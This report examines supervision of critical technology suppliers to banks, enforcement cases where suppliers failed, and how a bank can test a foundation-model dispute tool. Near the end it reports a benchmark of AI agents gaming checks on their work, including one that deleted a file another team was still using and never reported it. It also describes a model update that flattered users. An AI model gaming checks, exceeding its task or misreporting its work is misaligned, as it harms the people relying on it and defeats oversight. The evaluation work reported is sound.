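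Designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, especially during major incidents. The first four designations, covering parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a dedicated model developer. The law doesn't limit the number of designated companies, but the government expects it to remain small.

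Regulators oversee only the specific services that matter to the whole financial system. The designation of Amazon's cloud company does not by itself mean that they examine how it hosts foundation models. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

Someone also has to pay for this supervision, and the regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover its cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If designated companies pay, they will probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but each bank's share should be far smaller than what it would pay to examine the supplier on its own.

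### Wrong answers without an outage

The three regimes mainly check whether a service keeps running and stays secure. EU regulators worry about an outage at a provider that many banks use, as Insurance Journal (2025) explained when the EU published its list. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explicitly limits oversight to resilience. A model that answers every request within a second but wrongly rejects valid claims could pass these checks.

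Supporters can reply that the law allows more. Under the Bank Service Company Act, an agency can examine a service to the same extent as if the bank performed it itself, and a bank's own work includes investigating disputes properly. The trade groups have encouraged regulators to consider model risk when examining service providers. In the EU, DORA's criteria for designating a provider include the effect its large-scale failure would have on the "stability, continuity or quality" of financial services. A model update that made decisions worse at hundreds of banks would affect quality even if nothing went offline.

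Examiners could also do much without judging a model's answers. They could ask how a developer tests a new version, which kinds of error would stop a release, how much notice customers receive, and how long the old version stays available. Bank examiners have asked such questions about software changes for years. They would not find every fault this way, but they would learn whether customers have a fair chance to find faults themselves.

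Public supervision will probably help less with faults that appear only in one vendor's product, because neither an examiner nor the developer can test a general-purpose model for every use.

### Suppliers outside the lists

A list of the largest suppliers may also miss the ones that cause trouble. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, contrasts the companies on the EU list with the non-listed providers behind disruptive incidents. The criteria measure how much damage a failure would do, so the list can include a well-run cloud company and leave out a careless smaller vendor. Choosing suppliers this way is reasonable when there are few examiners, provided banks keep checking the smaller vendors.

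Foreign suppliers are also harder to supervise. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* describes doubts about how far EU regulators can exert authority over foreign technology companies. DORA deals with this partly by barring EU financial firms from using a critical provider based outside the EU unless it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation. The regulators also have power over the customers, so a company that wants to sell to European banks cannot ignore them. But they would find it harder to inspect model training in California.

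British and EU authorities have agreed to cooperate on overseeing critical providers (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). Five corporate groups are on both the British and EU lists of these providers: Amazon, Bloomberg, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

### Designation and approval

A supplier's place on an official list means only that its failure could do a great deal of damage. Some banks will be tempted to treat a listing as a sign of quality, and a purchasing manager may spend less time checking the host, believing that the Bank of England is already doing so.

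The FCA states that designation is "not the same as authorisation", and Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), a law firm's note, warns firms not to substitute designation for their own outsourcing checks. The warning may not be enough, because a supplier's sales staff can truthfully tell a bank that three regulators oversee the company, and few people will ask which of its services that oversight covers.

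It would be better for regulators to publish which services they examined and what they left out, so that banks would know what they still had to check. DORA partly does this by requiring national regulators to tell financial firms about the risks identified in recommendations to a provider. A bank that hears about a specific weakness is less likely to assume that regulators have approved the provider.

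### Firms without a financial supervisor

All three regimes exist for the financial sector. Retailers that use the same foundation model to decide refunds and employers that use it to screen job applicants have no equivalent authority examining the company that hosts it. They also cannot read the confidential findings that banks receive.

Companies outside banking may benefit indirectly. If bank regulators persuade a developer to test updates more thoroughly, every customer gets the better-tested version, because maintaining a worse one for everyone else would cost more. These companies benefit less from measures that a supplier can limit to some customers. A host could, for example, give banks six months' notice of a change and a retailer only two weeks. In the EU, the AI Office can also enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers whatever their customers' industry, though those duties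 concern documentation more than the performance of a particular product.

### The dispute tool under public supervision

The dispute tool's vendor could fall under the Bank Service Company Act, since it does work the bank would otherwise do itself. But if it serves ten regional banks, the agencies would have little reason to examine it ahead of a core banking company with a thousand clients. An examination of the host would probably cover its security and reliability, which were not at fault.

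Suppose instead that the bank were in the EU and the vendor ran its tool on Microsoft's cloud. The authorities could examine how Microsoft handles model updates and recommend that it give customers longer notice, or get their consent, before moving them to a new version. A consent requirement would have overridden the vendor's automatic updates, so someone at the vendor would have seen the change before it took effect. If Microsoft accepted the recommendation, it would apply to every vendor on the service, whereas a bank could get the same protection only through its own vendor's contract.

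Even if regulators supervised the developer directly, someone at the vendor would still have to run the tests. Supervision would have added little, because the developer's own results showed an improvement on most tasks, and the developer had no reason to try the new version with this vendor's instructions.

A regulator's best chance of finding the fault is by examining the banks' appeals figures. None of the three regimes provides for collecting these figures, but bank supervisors already have the power to request them from their own banks without designating any suppliers.

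## What happened to firms whose suppliers failed

Making the deploying firm answerable is meant to make it check its suppliers. Regulators penalised firms for suppliers' failures long before foundation models existed, and their published orders give some evidence of whether the threat of penalties works. Most of these cases concern ordinary services such as call centres and card processing, but in one the supplied product was itself a model: facial recognition software bought by the retailer Rite Aid.

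### Sales calls and old hard drives

In July 2012 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) brought its first enforcement action, against the card issuer Capital One. Most of the bank's customers had to activate new cards by phoning a call centre run by another company. According to the CFPB's *Stipulation and Consent Order* (2012), a routine call took two minutes or less. Calls with customers who had subprime cards or low credit limits averaged seven to eight minutes, and the operator also tried to sell them credit monitoring and payment protection. Payment protection cancelled some card debt after events such as death or unemployment.

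Capital One wrote scripts for these calls, but the operators often departed from them. They told some customers that the products were free or would improve their credit scores. They also sold payment protection to unemployed people, who could not claim for the job they had already lost. About two million customers bought or kept the products through these calls, and paid at least $140 million in fees and interest. The CFPB faulted the bank's compliance monitoring, management of service providers and quality assurance, which had failed to prevent, find or correct the false statements.

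The CFPB ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million and pay a $25 million penalty. The OCC added a $35 million penalty and $10 million in refunds, for a total of $210 million, according to American Banker's *Capital One Penalized by CFPB for Card Sales Practices*. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB's examiners had reviewed a sample of calls, and Capital One could have done the same, checking the calls against its own scripts.

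In 2016 Morgan Stanley's wealth management business closed two data centres whose equipment held customer data. According to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), the firm hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data. The movers sold thousands of devices to another company, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The firm never recovered most of the devices.

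The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) states that Morgan Stanley's two banks had not properly assessed the risks of the job or of using subcontractors, chosen the vendor with enough care, or monitored its work, and that they had no adequate inventory of the data on the devices. The OCC fined them $60 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later fined the group's brokerage company $35 million over a wider set of failures affecting about 15 million customers. In one of these, the firm found that 42 branch servers were missing and that it had left the encryption on such devices switched off for years, a mistake that no check on a supplier would have caught.

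### An outage two contracts away

Raphaels, a small British bank, issued prepaid and charge cards. It hired companies called programme managers to run its card schemes, and they hired card processors to approve or decline each payment. On Christmas Eve 2015 one processor's systems failed for more than eight hours. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2019) records that 3,367 customers could not use their cards and that the processor declined 5,356 payments, worth £558,400.

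The processor was Raphaels' fourth party, so this case bears on the view that a firm should check only its direct suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, rejected that limit in its *Final Notice* (2019), writing that a firm's duty extends to subcontractors that provide critical services. The PRA found that Raphaels had no formal requirements for checking processors and relied almost entirely on the programme managers, without telling them what it expected. Supporters of the direct-supplier rule could accept the criticism about the programme managers, since their rule also requires a bank to check how its vendor oversees subcontractors.

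Raphaels also had more access to the processor than a bank usually has to a model developer. It approved each processor, had a short agreement with it, and could ask to see its plan for recovering from a failure.

Raphaels had also been warned about the processor before the Christmas Eve outage. In April 2014 the same processor had a smaller outage that affected 57 customers. The processor reported a weakness in its backup system and said it had needed to restart its systems by hand. Raphaels accepted its assurance that it had dealt with the problem. Later that year someone at the bank reviewed the processor's recovery plan and noted "some cause for concern", because the plan did not cover everyday system failures. The PRA found no evidence that anyone followed this up before the Christmas Eve outage.

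Raphaels' safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. Its outsourcing policy called for "comprehensive" service level agreements, which set the standard a supplier must meet, but its contracts with programme managers did not include them. None of the three affected programme managers had completed its questionnaire about recovery plans. The contracts required processors to be able to restore services within four hours, but the outage lasted twice that long.

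The FCA fined Raphaels £775,100 and the PRA fined it £1,121,512, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling early. Together, the fines were more than three times the value of the declined payments. The Bank of England's *FCA and PRA jointly fine Raphaels Bank £1.89m for outsourcing failings* (2019) gives a slightly lower total because it misstates the PRA's fine.

### TSB and the executive in charge

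After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought the British bank TSB, TSB had to move its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. It hired SABIS, Sabadell's own technology subsidiaries, to design, build and run the platform, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* to Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. Technology's Legal Edge's *Managing migration and go live risk* (2023) reports that SABIS relied on 85 other companies. The main move, in April 2018, left many customers unable to use their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

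SABIS had confirmed that it was ready, but with qualifications. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge also notes the FCA's apparent concern that TSB left too little time after testing to consider its readiness. The decision to go ahead was TSB's, and it could have delayed the move until SABIS had removed the qualifications.

The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022), and the PRA fined it £18.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2022). The PRA based its fine on breaches of two of its general rules, one requiring skill, care and diligence and the other responsible and effective control of a firm's affairs. TSB's supplier, SABIS, paid no regulatory fine. According to a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank*, the regulators had no enforcement powers over SABIS and fined the regulated firm, as they usually do.

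The PRA then fined Abarca £81,620, discounted from £116,600, after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised SABIS properly. The power to fine him comes from the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced for banks in 2016. Banks must make named senior managers responsible for particular areas, and the Bank of England notes that one of these is compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules.

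A bank's shareholders bear the cost of its fines, but Abarca was fined personally. His fine was under 0.2 per cent of what TSB paid, so the damage to a career probably deters executives more than the money does. Naming a manager in advance may also help before anything goes wrong, because that person has a reason to ask what a supplier's qualified assurance leaves out. If the bank with the card-dispute tool were British, one of its senior managers would already be responsible for compliance with the outsourcing rules. American banks have no equivalent regime.

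### A bank behind other companies' apps

In some American partnerships, a financial technology company deals with customers while a bank they may never have heard of holds their money. Evolve Bank & Trust was one of these banks. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered it to improve its oversight of its partners, after examiners found in 2023 that it lacked an effective framework for managing the risks. The order included no fine, but it barred the bank from taking on new partners of this kind without its supervisors' approval. For a bank whose growth depends on such partners, that restriction can cost more than a modest fine.

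One of Evolve's partners was Synapse, a company whose records connected app users to their deposits. Synapse went bankrupt in April 2024, and many people could not reach their savings. The Federal Reserve said its order against Evolve was independent of the bankruptcy. In 2025 the CFPB reached a settlement with Synapse that included a one-dollar penalty, meant to let victims claim compensation from a fund the CFPB runs. By then the supplier had nothing left to pay with, an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

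### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law across most industries, brought its case against Rite Aid in December 2023. According to the complaint, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. Rite Aid bought the software from outside vendors and built its own database of suspects' photographs. The software compared shoppers' faces, captured on camera, with the database and alerted employees when it found a match. Employees might then follow the shopper, ask them to leave, search them or call the police.

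The software produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it issued more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores for a single photograph in the database. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it or ask the vendors whether they had. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty about the accuracy or reliability of the results. Rite Aid could reasonably have treated that clause as a reason to do its own testing. Anthropic's standard terms contain a similar disclaimer, so a deployer that buys a product built on a foundation model may well face one too.

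Rite Aid also made the results worse. It filled the database with poor-quality images, some from security cameras and employees' phones, on which even a good model would have performed poorly. It did not adequately train staff to expect false matches. Once the system was running, the company had no procedure for tracking how often its alerts were wrong, though employees met the flagged people in person and often could have found out.

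The FTC's case rested on the company's failure to take reasonable precautions with a tool that could humiliate people or lead to their arrest. The agency did not have to show why the software made mistakes, how its makers had trained it, or whether another product would have done better. A deployer could therefore have defended itself with evidence of testing, good photographs, trained staff and a log of errors, all of which were within its control, but not by proving that the fault lay in the vendor's model.

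Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell other companies that had received the data to do the same. If Rite Aid later adopts a similar system, it must test the system under realistic conditions before use and at least once a year afterwards, and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. Because the order requires repeated testing, it is a more useful model for AI than the older outsourcing cases. The settlement included no fine, and Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier.

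The FTC took no action against the vendors in this case. It has pursued other AI suppliers mainly for false advertising. In December 2024 it settled with IntelliVision, a facial recognition developer that could not support its claims that its software was highly accurate and free of bias. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when testing had put the figure at 53 per cent. The FTC would find it hard to bring this kind of case against a vendor that makes no claims about accuracy.

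The FTC has also retreated from holding suppliers responsible for what their customers do. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, a writing tool, arguing that the tool gave customers the means to produce fake reviews. In December 2025 it set the order aside, concluding that its complaint had not shown that Rytr broke the law and that the order burdened AI innovation.

### What the authorities faulted

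| Firm | What the supplier did | Penalty on the firm | Action against the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One (2012) | Sold add-on products by phone | $60 million, plus about $150 million in refunds | Two product suppliers, in a separate case |
| Raphaels (2019) | Approved card payments | £1.9 million | None |
| Morgan Stanley (2020, 2022) | Disposed of old equipment | $95 million | None |
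| TSB (2022) | Built and ran a banking platform | £48.65 million | None, but an executive at TSB was personally liable |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Sold facial recognition software | None, but a five-year ban | None |
| Evolve (2024) | Ran apps and kept records | None, but limits on growth | Synapse, for one dollar |

In each case the authority punished the firm for something the firm itself had failed to do. The FCA says firms keep "full accountability" for their regulatory duties, but the duty it applied to Raphaels required only reasonable steps to avoid undue risk from relying on other companies. A firm can therefore be fully accountable for an outsourced service without breaking the rules every time the service fails.

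The omissions listed in the orders are also quite similar. The authorities criticised firms for choosing an unsuitable supplier, leaving the required standard out of the contract, not checking the results, and ignoring warnings. They did not expect anyone to rebuild the supplier's technology or read its code. A firm that had taken ordinary precautions would probably have escaped a penalty, though it might still have had to repay its customers. The orders cannot prove this, because regulators rarely publish cases in which they found a firm's checks adequate.

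Suppliers rarely paid refunds or penalties. In the Capital One case, the published actions included no penalty for the call centres that misled customers. The OCC (2012) also faulted the bank for unfair billing for credit monitoring products from two suppliers, Affinion and Intersections. In 2015 the CFPB made those companies pay roughly $10 million in refunds and penalties for similar billing on banks' credit cards. It could do so because federal law lets it pursue companies that provide services to banks.

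On the public record, deploying firms, not their suppliers, have paid the regulators. Much of this pattern reflects which firms regulators had the power to act against. British regulators had no such power over SABIS in 2018, and the regime for critical third parties now covers only a few large providers. Some suppliers may have compensated their customers under their contracts, but those payments seldom become public.

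### Whether penalties changed conduct

Raphaels is the closest case to a before-and-after test. The PRA had already fined it £1,278,165 in November 2015 for poor control of the outsourced finance work for its cash machines. The Bank of England's *PRA fines Raphaels Bank £1,278,165 for outsourcing failures* (2015) announced the fine 27 days before the Christmas Eve outage. The bank could not have repaired its processes in that time, but the PRA found that the failings continued until the end of 2016. By then the bank had designed new policies. In December 2017 an independent reviewer concluded that its controls broadly complied with the rules, subject to some recommendations.

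Raphaels improved only after a fine, an outage and an investigation, and under a new senior management team. The timing fits the view that penalties work, though new managers might have made the changes anyway.

The other repeat cases are less encouraging. In 2019, three years after the data centres closed, the OCC found similar weaknesses in Morgan Stanley's control of vendors. The firm had not yet been penalised, so this shows only that the original failure had not led it to fix its oversight. Rite Aid had been under an FTC order on data security since 2010, and in 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had broken that order by failing to oversee its service providers properly.

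No published dataset compares how carefully firms checked their suppliers before and after they or a competitor were penalized. In their complaints about examiners, trade groups describe bank staff spending large amounts of time on questionnaires and documents, which suggests that banks do respond to supervision. But Raphaels also had a policy and a questionnaire, and pressure from regulators can produce paperwork more easily than it produces actual monitoring, such as listening to calls.

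The size of a penalty may matter less than the chance of getting one, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that monitoring a supplier properly would cost a bank $300,000 a year, and that a bank that doesn't do it has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $20 million penalty. The expected penalty is $200,000 a year, so a bank that cared only about money would skip the monitoring. If regulators caught careless banks twice as often, the expected penalty would be $400,000 and monitoring would be cheaper. Nobody outside the agencies can estimate the real chance of a penalty.

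Published cases are a biased sample. Bank examiners raise most concerns privately, so a bank that fixed its vendor oversight after a confidential warning does not appear, and neither does one whose own checks caught the fault. Regulators tend to publish cases with many victims or striking facts, such as customers' data appearing on an auction site. All six firms settled, so no court tested the findings, and the authorities and the firms may have negotiated the wording. The cases are examples of carelessness that ended badly, but they don't show how common such carelessness is or how often careful firms suffer the same failures.

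### The August 2026 rule

American bank regulators have now made some of this enforcement harder for themselves. Much of it relies on their power under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to issue orders and fines for an "unsafe or unsound practice", which the Act does not define. Some courts have used a description that John Horne, a senior regulator, gave Congress in 1966, which covers conduct contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation whose "possible consequences" would be abnormal risk, loss or damage.

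On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a final rule with a narrower definition, which took effect on 2 November (OCC, 2026). The conduct must still be imprudent, but the test for harm is higher. If the conduct continued, it must be likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Conduct that has already caused material financial harm also counts. Harm to financial condition means losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk.

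The agencies declined requests to make consumer harm a ground in its own right. It counts only if it also threatens the bank's finances or involves a breach of law. Penalties for breaking a law remain available, and the rule applies only to future enforcement and supervision.

The change would make a considerable difference to some of the older cases. The OCC fined Morgan Stanley's banks $60 million for unsafe or unsound practices and for not following its information security guidelines. Losing hard drives would probably not do material damage to the finances of banks that size. The OCC might argue otherwise, since the agencies accept that a data theft can bring serious costs and they apply a lower threshold to riskier banks. The guidelines would help the OCC less than they once did, because the agencies now say that failing to follow guidelines is not a violation of law. The change would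 not affect the SEC's fine, which rested on the SEC's own privacy rules, or the CFPB's case against Capital One, because deceiving customers is illegal regardless of its effect on a bank's capital.

The PRA also works to protect banks' "safety and soundness". After an outage stopped about £558,000 of payments, it treated Raphaels' oversight of critical suppliers as an integral part of that work. Under the American definition, however, the same outage would probably not count unless it threatened the bank's finances.

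The rule also limits what examiners can do short of a fine. They may issue a formal notice, called a matter requiring attention, only for a risk of material financial harm or an actual breach of banking law. The harm must be reasonable to expect, though it can be less likely than the harm needed to find an unsafe practice. The agencies intend to issue notices about breaches of law only for substantive ones, such as those that form a pattern or involve more than minimal customer harm or refunds. For lesser concerns, examiners can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to act on. Examiners cannot demand a plan in response or track what the bank does.

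Under the rule, examiners now step in after a vendor's tool causes harm rather than when a bank fails to monitor it. If a bank has no monitoring but its card-dispute tool still works, an examiner who might once have required better oversight of the vendor can now probably offer only an observation. If the update makes another bank's tool reject valid claims, and those refusals break Regulation Z, the examiner can act on the pattern or on the refunds owed, but by then customers have already lost money.

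The OCC and the FDIC will not issue these notices over federal consumer finance law to banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave that job to the CFPB. In April 2025 an internal CFPB memo set out plans to halve the agency's examinations. A regional bank just above the threshold could therefore have a faulty dispute tool for some time before any federal examiner asked about it.

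Refunds for people who never complained may also become less common. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the OCC's revised manuals limit when examiners may require a "lookback", a review of past transactions. They may do so only in specified circumstances and after weighing the benefits against the costs. Reopening every claim rejected since an update would be a lookback, and the bank has little financial reason to do that unless examiners require it.

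The agencies argue that examiners had spent too much effort on policies, documentation and other matters unlikely to bring down a bank. They cite Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure as evidence that examiners should concentrate on material financial risk. Some of the 36 comments they received objected that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, but that weaknesses such as unsupported operating systems could still qualify as material financial risks because attackers often use them to disrupt banks.

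The argument is reasonable if the purpose of supervision is to prevent bank failures. None of the supplier failures at Capital One, Raphaels or Morgan Stanley came close to causing one, as the victims were mostly customers. But the argument doesn't cover AI tools that treat customers unfairly while saving the bank money. The OCC expects to take fewer enforcement actions on this ground, and estimates that dealing with fewer formal notices will save banks more than $100 million a year. If firms check suppliers partly because they fear supervisors, they will probably do less checking as that fear declines.

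PwC expects banks' own judgments about risk to carry more weight as formal findings decline. It also notes that the rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, which has adopted a similar focus on material financial risk without a formal rule. A state bank supervised by the Federal Reserve may therefore face different treatment from one supervised by the FDIC.

The agencies had proposed to apply the new definition to bank employees and directors too, but they dropped the idea, so individuals remain under the old standard. They reasoned that one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank, so the person could escape penalty and repeat the behaviour at a smaller one. In principle, an executive who neglected a supplier could now have engaged in an unsafe practice even if the bank had not. Regulators seem unlikely to use this often, but it preserves some personal accountability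 in American law.

### What carries over to foundation models

The firms could have found most of these failures without special expertise. Capital One could have listened to calls, Raphaels could have followed up its reviewer's concern, and Morgan Stanley could have asked whether the movers knew how to wipe a disk. At Rite Aid, counting the alerts for each photograph would have exposed the problem, because one person could not have been in 130 stores in five days. Similar checks would work for many AI systems, including the dispute tool, without access to the developer.

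The older cases are also relevant to supplier assurances. TSB had a qualified confirmation from its supplier, and Rite Aid's contract disclaimed accuracy. A bank that receives a developer's general test results through its vendor is in a similar position, because the results may be true but not cover the bank's use of the model. Signing off on such a document without asking what it leaves out is the kind of omission that regulators have punished.

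Other lessons apply less well to AI models. Capital One could compare each call with a script, and a disk either holds customer data or does not. Judging a card dispute means weighing evidence, and two careful employees may disagree about a close case. A bank therefore has to define a wrong answer before it can measure how often a model gives one.

Faults in an AI model also spread differently from human ones. A call-centre operator who ignores the script misleads the customers on their own calls, and a supervisor can retrain that operator, whereas a model update can change every decision at once without anyone in the chain breaking a rule.

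TSB's case is probably the banking case most like a long AI supply chain. Its new platform depended on 85 companies that supplied SABIS, and the bank could not have inspected each one. But it could still test the whole platform and delay the move, and the regulators fined it for how it managed that decision.

No firm in these six cases was punished for a fault that reasonable checks would have missed. The cases so far therefore give little support to critics who fear that deployers will have to answer for hidden defects in someone else's model. But they include only one bought-in model, and its failures were visible to anyone who counted. None of the cases involved a subtle fault in a foundation model that a careful bank had looked for and not found.

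## What a deployer can learn by testing

The firms in the enforcement cases could have found most of their suppliers' failures with ordinary checks. People who want the deployer to answer for everything go further, and argue that a firm can learn how an AI model behaves through black-box testing, in which a tester sends inputs and studies the outputs without seeing how the model works inside. In the card-dispute example, the bank can test the tool even if the developer tells it nothing, because it has old disputes, staff who can judge them and a record of appeals.

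### Testing through the product

In the simplest test, the bank runs old disputes with known answers through the tool and counts the mistakes. An answer may be known because, for example, a courier later confirmed that a parcel had gone to another address. The bank's own past decisions make a poor answer key, because staff make mistakes and some customers with valid claims never appealed. Having two experienced employees judge each case separately is safer. If each takes 15 minutes per case and costs $50 an hour, 300 cases cost $7,500. With another $2,500 for running the cases and writing up the results, the test costs $10,000, and the bank can reuse the answers when the model changes.

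The bank can also have the tool and its staff decide the same live claims separately for a few weeks, while a senior employee reviews the disagreements. This tests the tool on current claims and shows how often the staff are wrong. People make mistakes even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple questions for AI models, gave each original question to four people and kept only those that at least three of them solved. Even so, 9 per cent of the individual answers were wrong. This method misses claims on which the staff and the tool make the same mistake, because nobody reviews them.

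Once the tool is live, the bank learns more from reviewing a random sample of rejections each week than from counting successful appeals, because the sample includes customers who never complained.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the tool decides all 300 old disputes correctly. If its errors are independent, a tool that gets 1 per cent of claims wrong would do this about one time in 20 (0.99^300 is about 4.9 per cent). The result is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 wrong decisions a year if the bank decides 100,000 claims.

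The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Wrong decisions in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many cases. Testing 3,000 disputes would cost $75,000, at $25 a case for the two employees' time, and a regional bank might reasonably decline to spend that. A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

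The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but old disputes may not be. Kelly and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's failures on variants of the same question, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the model either passes all the variants or fails them all. For the 12 best models, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20. Suppose the bank's 300 disputes came from 30 merchants, ten from each, and the correlation between results for the same merchant was 0.15. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (9 × 0.15), or 2.35. The 300 disputes would then count as only about 128 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 2.3 per cent.

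A clean result also reveals little about rare kinds of dispute. If parcels sent to the wrong address account for 5 per cent of disputes, a random set of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if the model gets all 15 right, its failure rate on such disputes could still be 18 per cent. A bank worried about misdelivered parcels should therefore add a hundred or so of these disputes to the test and report their results separately.

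The limit applies only to the model version the bank tested and to claims like those in the test. It lapses when the vendor moves to a new version. It can also lapse while the model stays the same, for example if a large retailer rewrites its delivery notices or the bank starts sending the tool a type of dispute that staff used to handle.

### The same question more than once

Testers often put each case to a tool once, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Kelly and colleagues measured how much this matters by putting a benchmark of 544 questions to 18 models, six times each. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple formatting rule.

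The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly, four times each, and the same five models averaged 86 per cent. Models with similar single-try scores can differ a good deal in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

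When a model's answer to a question varies between runs, whether it passes a single run is a matter of luck. The bank should therefore run each old dispute several times and treat a mixed result as a fault. Otherwise, two customers with near-identical claims could get different answers, which the bank would struggle to explain to either.

These percentages are not estimates of how often a dispute tool will fail, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and a group of 16 answers fails if any one of them is wrong. The kinds of error are more useful to the bank. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and cardholders often send photographs of damaged goods or scanned receipts, so a test that used only typed claims would miss such errors.

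The results also depend on how much computing a model does before it answers, which customers can usually set. When Kelly and colleagues changed this setting from high to low on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent. On arithmetic and rule-following questions it fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent. A vendor could lower the setting to save money and truthfully tell the bank that it had not changed the model.

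Buying a second model to check the first gives limited assurance because both may fail on the same inputs. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they seldom failed the other three.

### How much models differ

Outsiders can also compare models on behaviour that a bank would struggle to test itself. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they satisfy a check on their work without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

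Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost eight times the rate for Neon. A vendor that says only that its tool runs on "a Google model" has therefore told the bank very little, and the bank should ask for the exact model and version.

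The margins of error are wide enough that small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. But the gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. The scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat that ordinary office work may not, and the vendor's instructions could make a model behave better or worse. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

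In the dispute tool, cheating might mean closing a claim without opening the customer's attachments. Some of those decisions would be right anyway, so a test that checked only the decisions would understate the problem. The bank would also need a log of which files the tool had opened, which the vendor can supply without the developer's help.

### Changes that customers did not expect

Customers cannot always tell when a model changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Willison (2025), a software developer, notes in a commentary of the same title that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.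 A firm whose staff relied on ChatGPT would have used several different models under one name. The April update concerned ChatGPT itself, so it does not show that vendors using OpenAI's models through their own software had the same problem.

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models, rather than a new model version, intermittently made the answers worse. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reports that one fault affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, according to Briefly's excerpt of a report by the technology site InfoQ. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. Anthropic closed the case on 17 September, according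 to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

A contract clause requiring notice of new versions would not have helped, because Anthropic had not released a new version. Testing might not have helped much either. Suppose the share of affected requests had stayed at its 16 per cent peak for a whole week, and one in ten of those requests had led to a wrong decision. The tool's error rate would have risen by 1.6 percentage points, which is less than one extra mistake on average in a weekly sample of 50 decisions.

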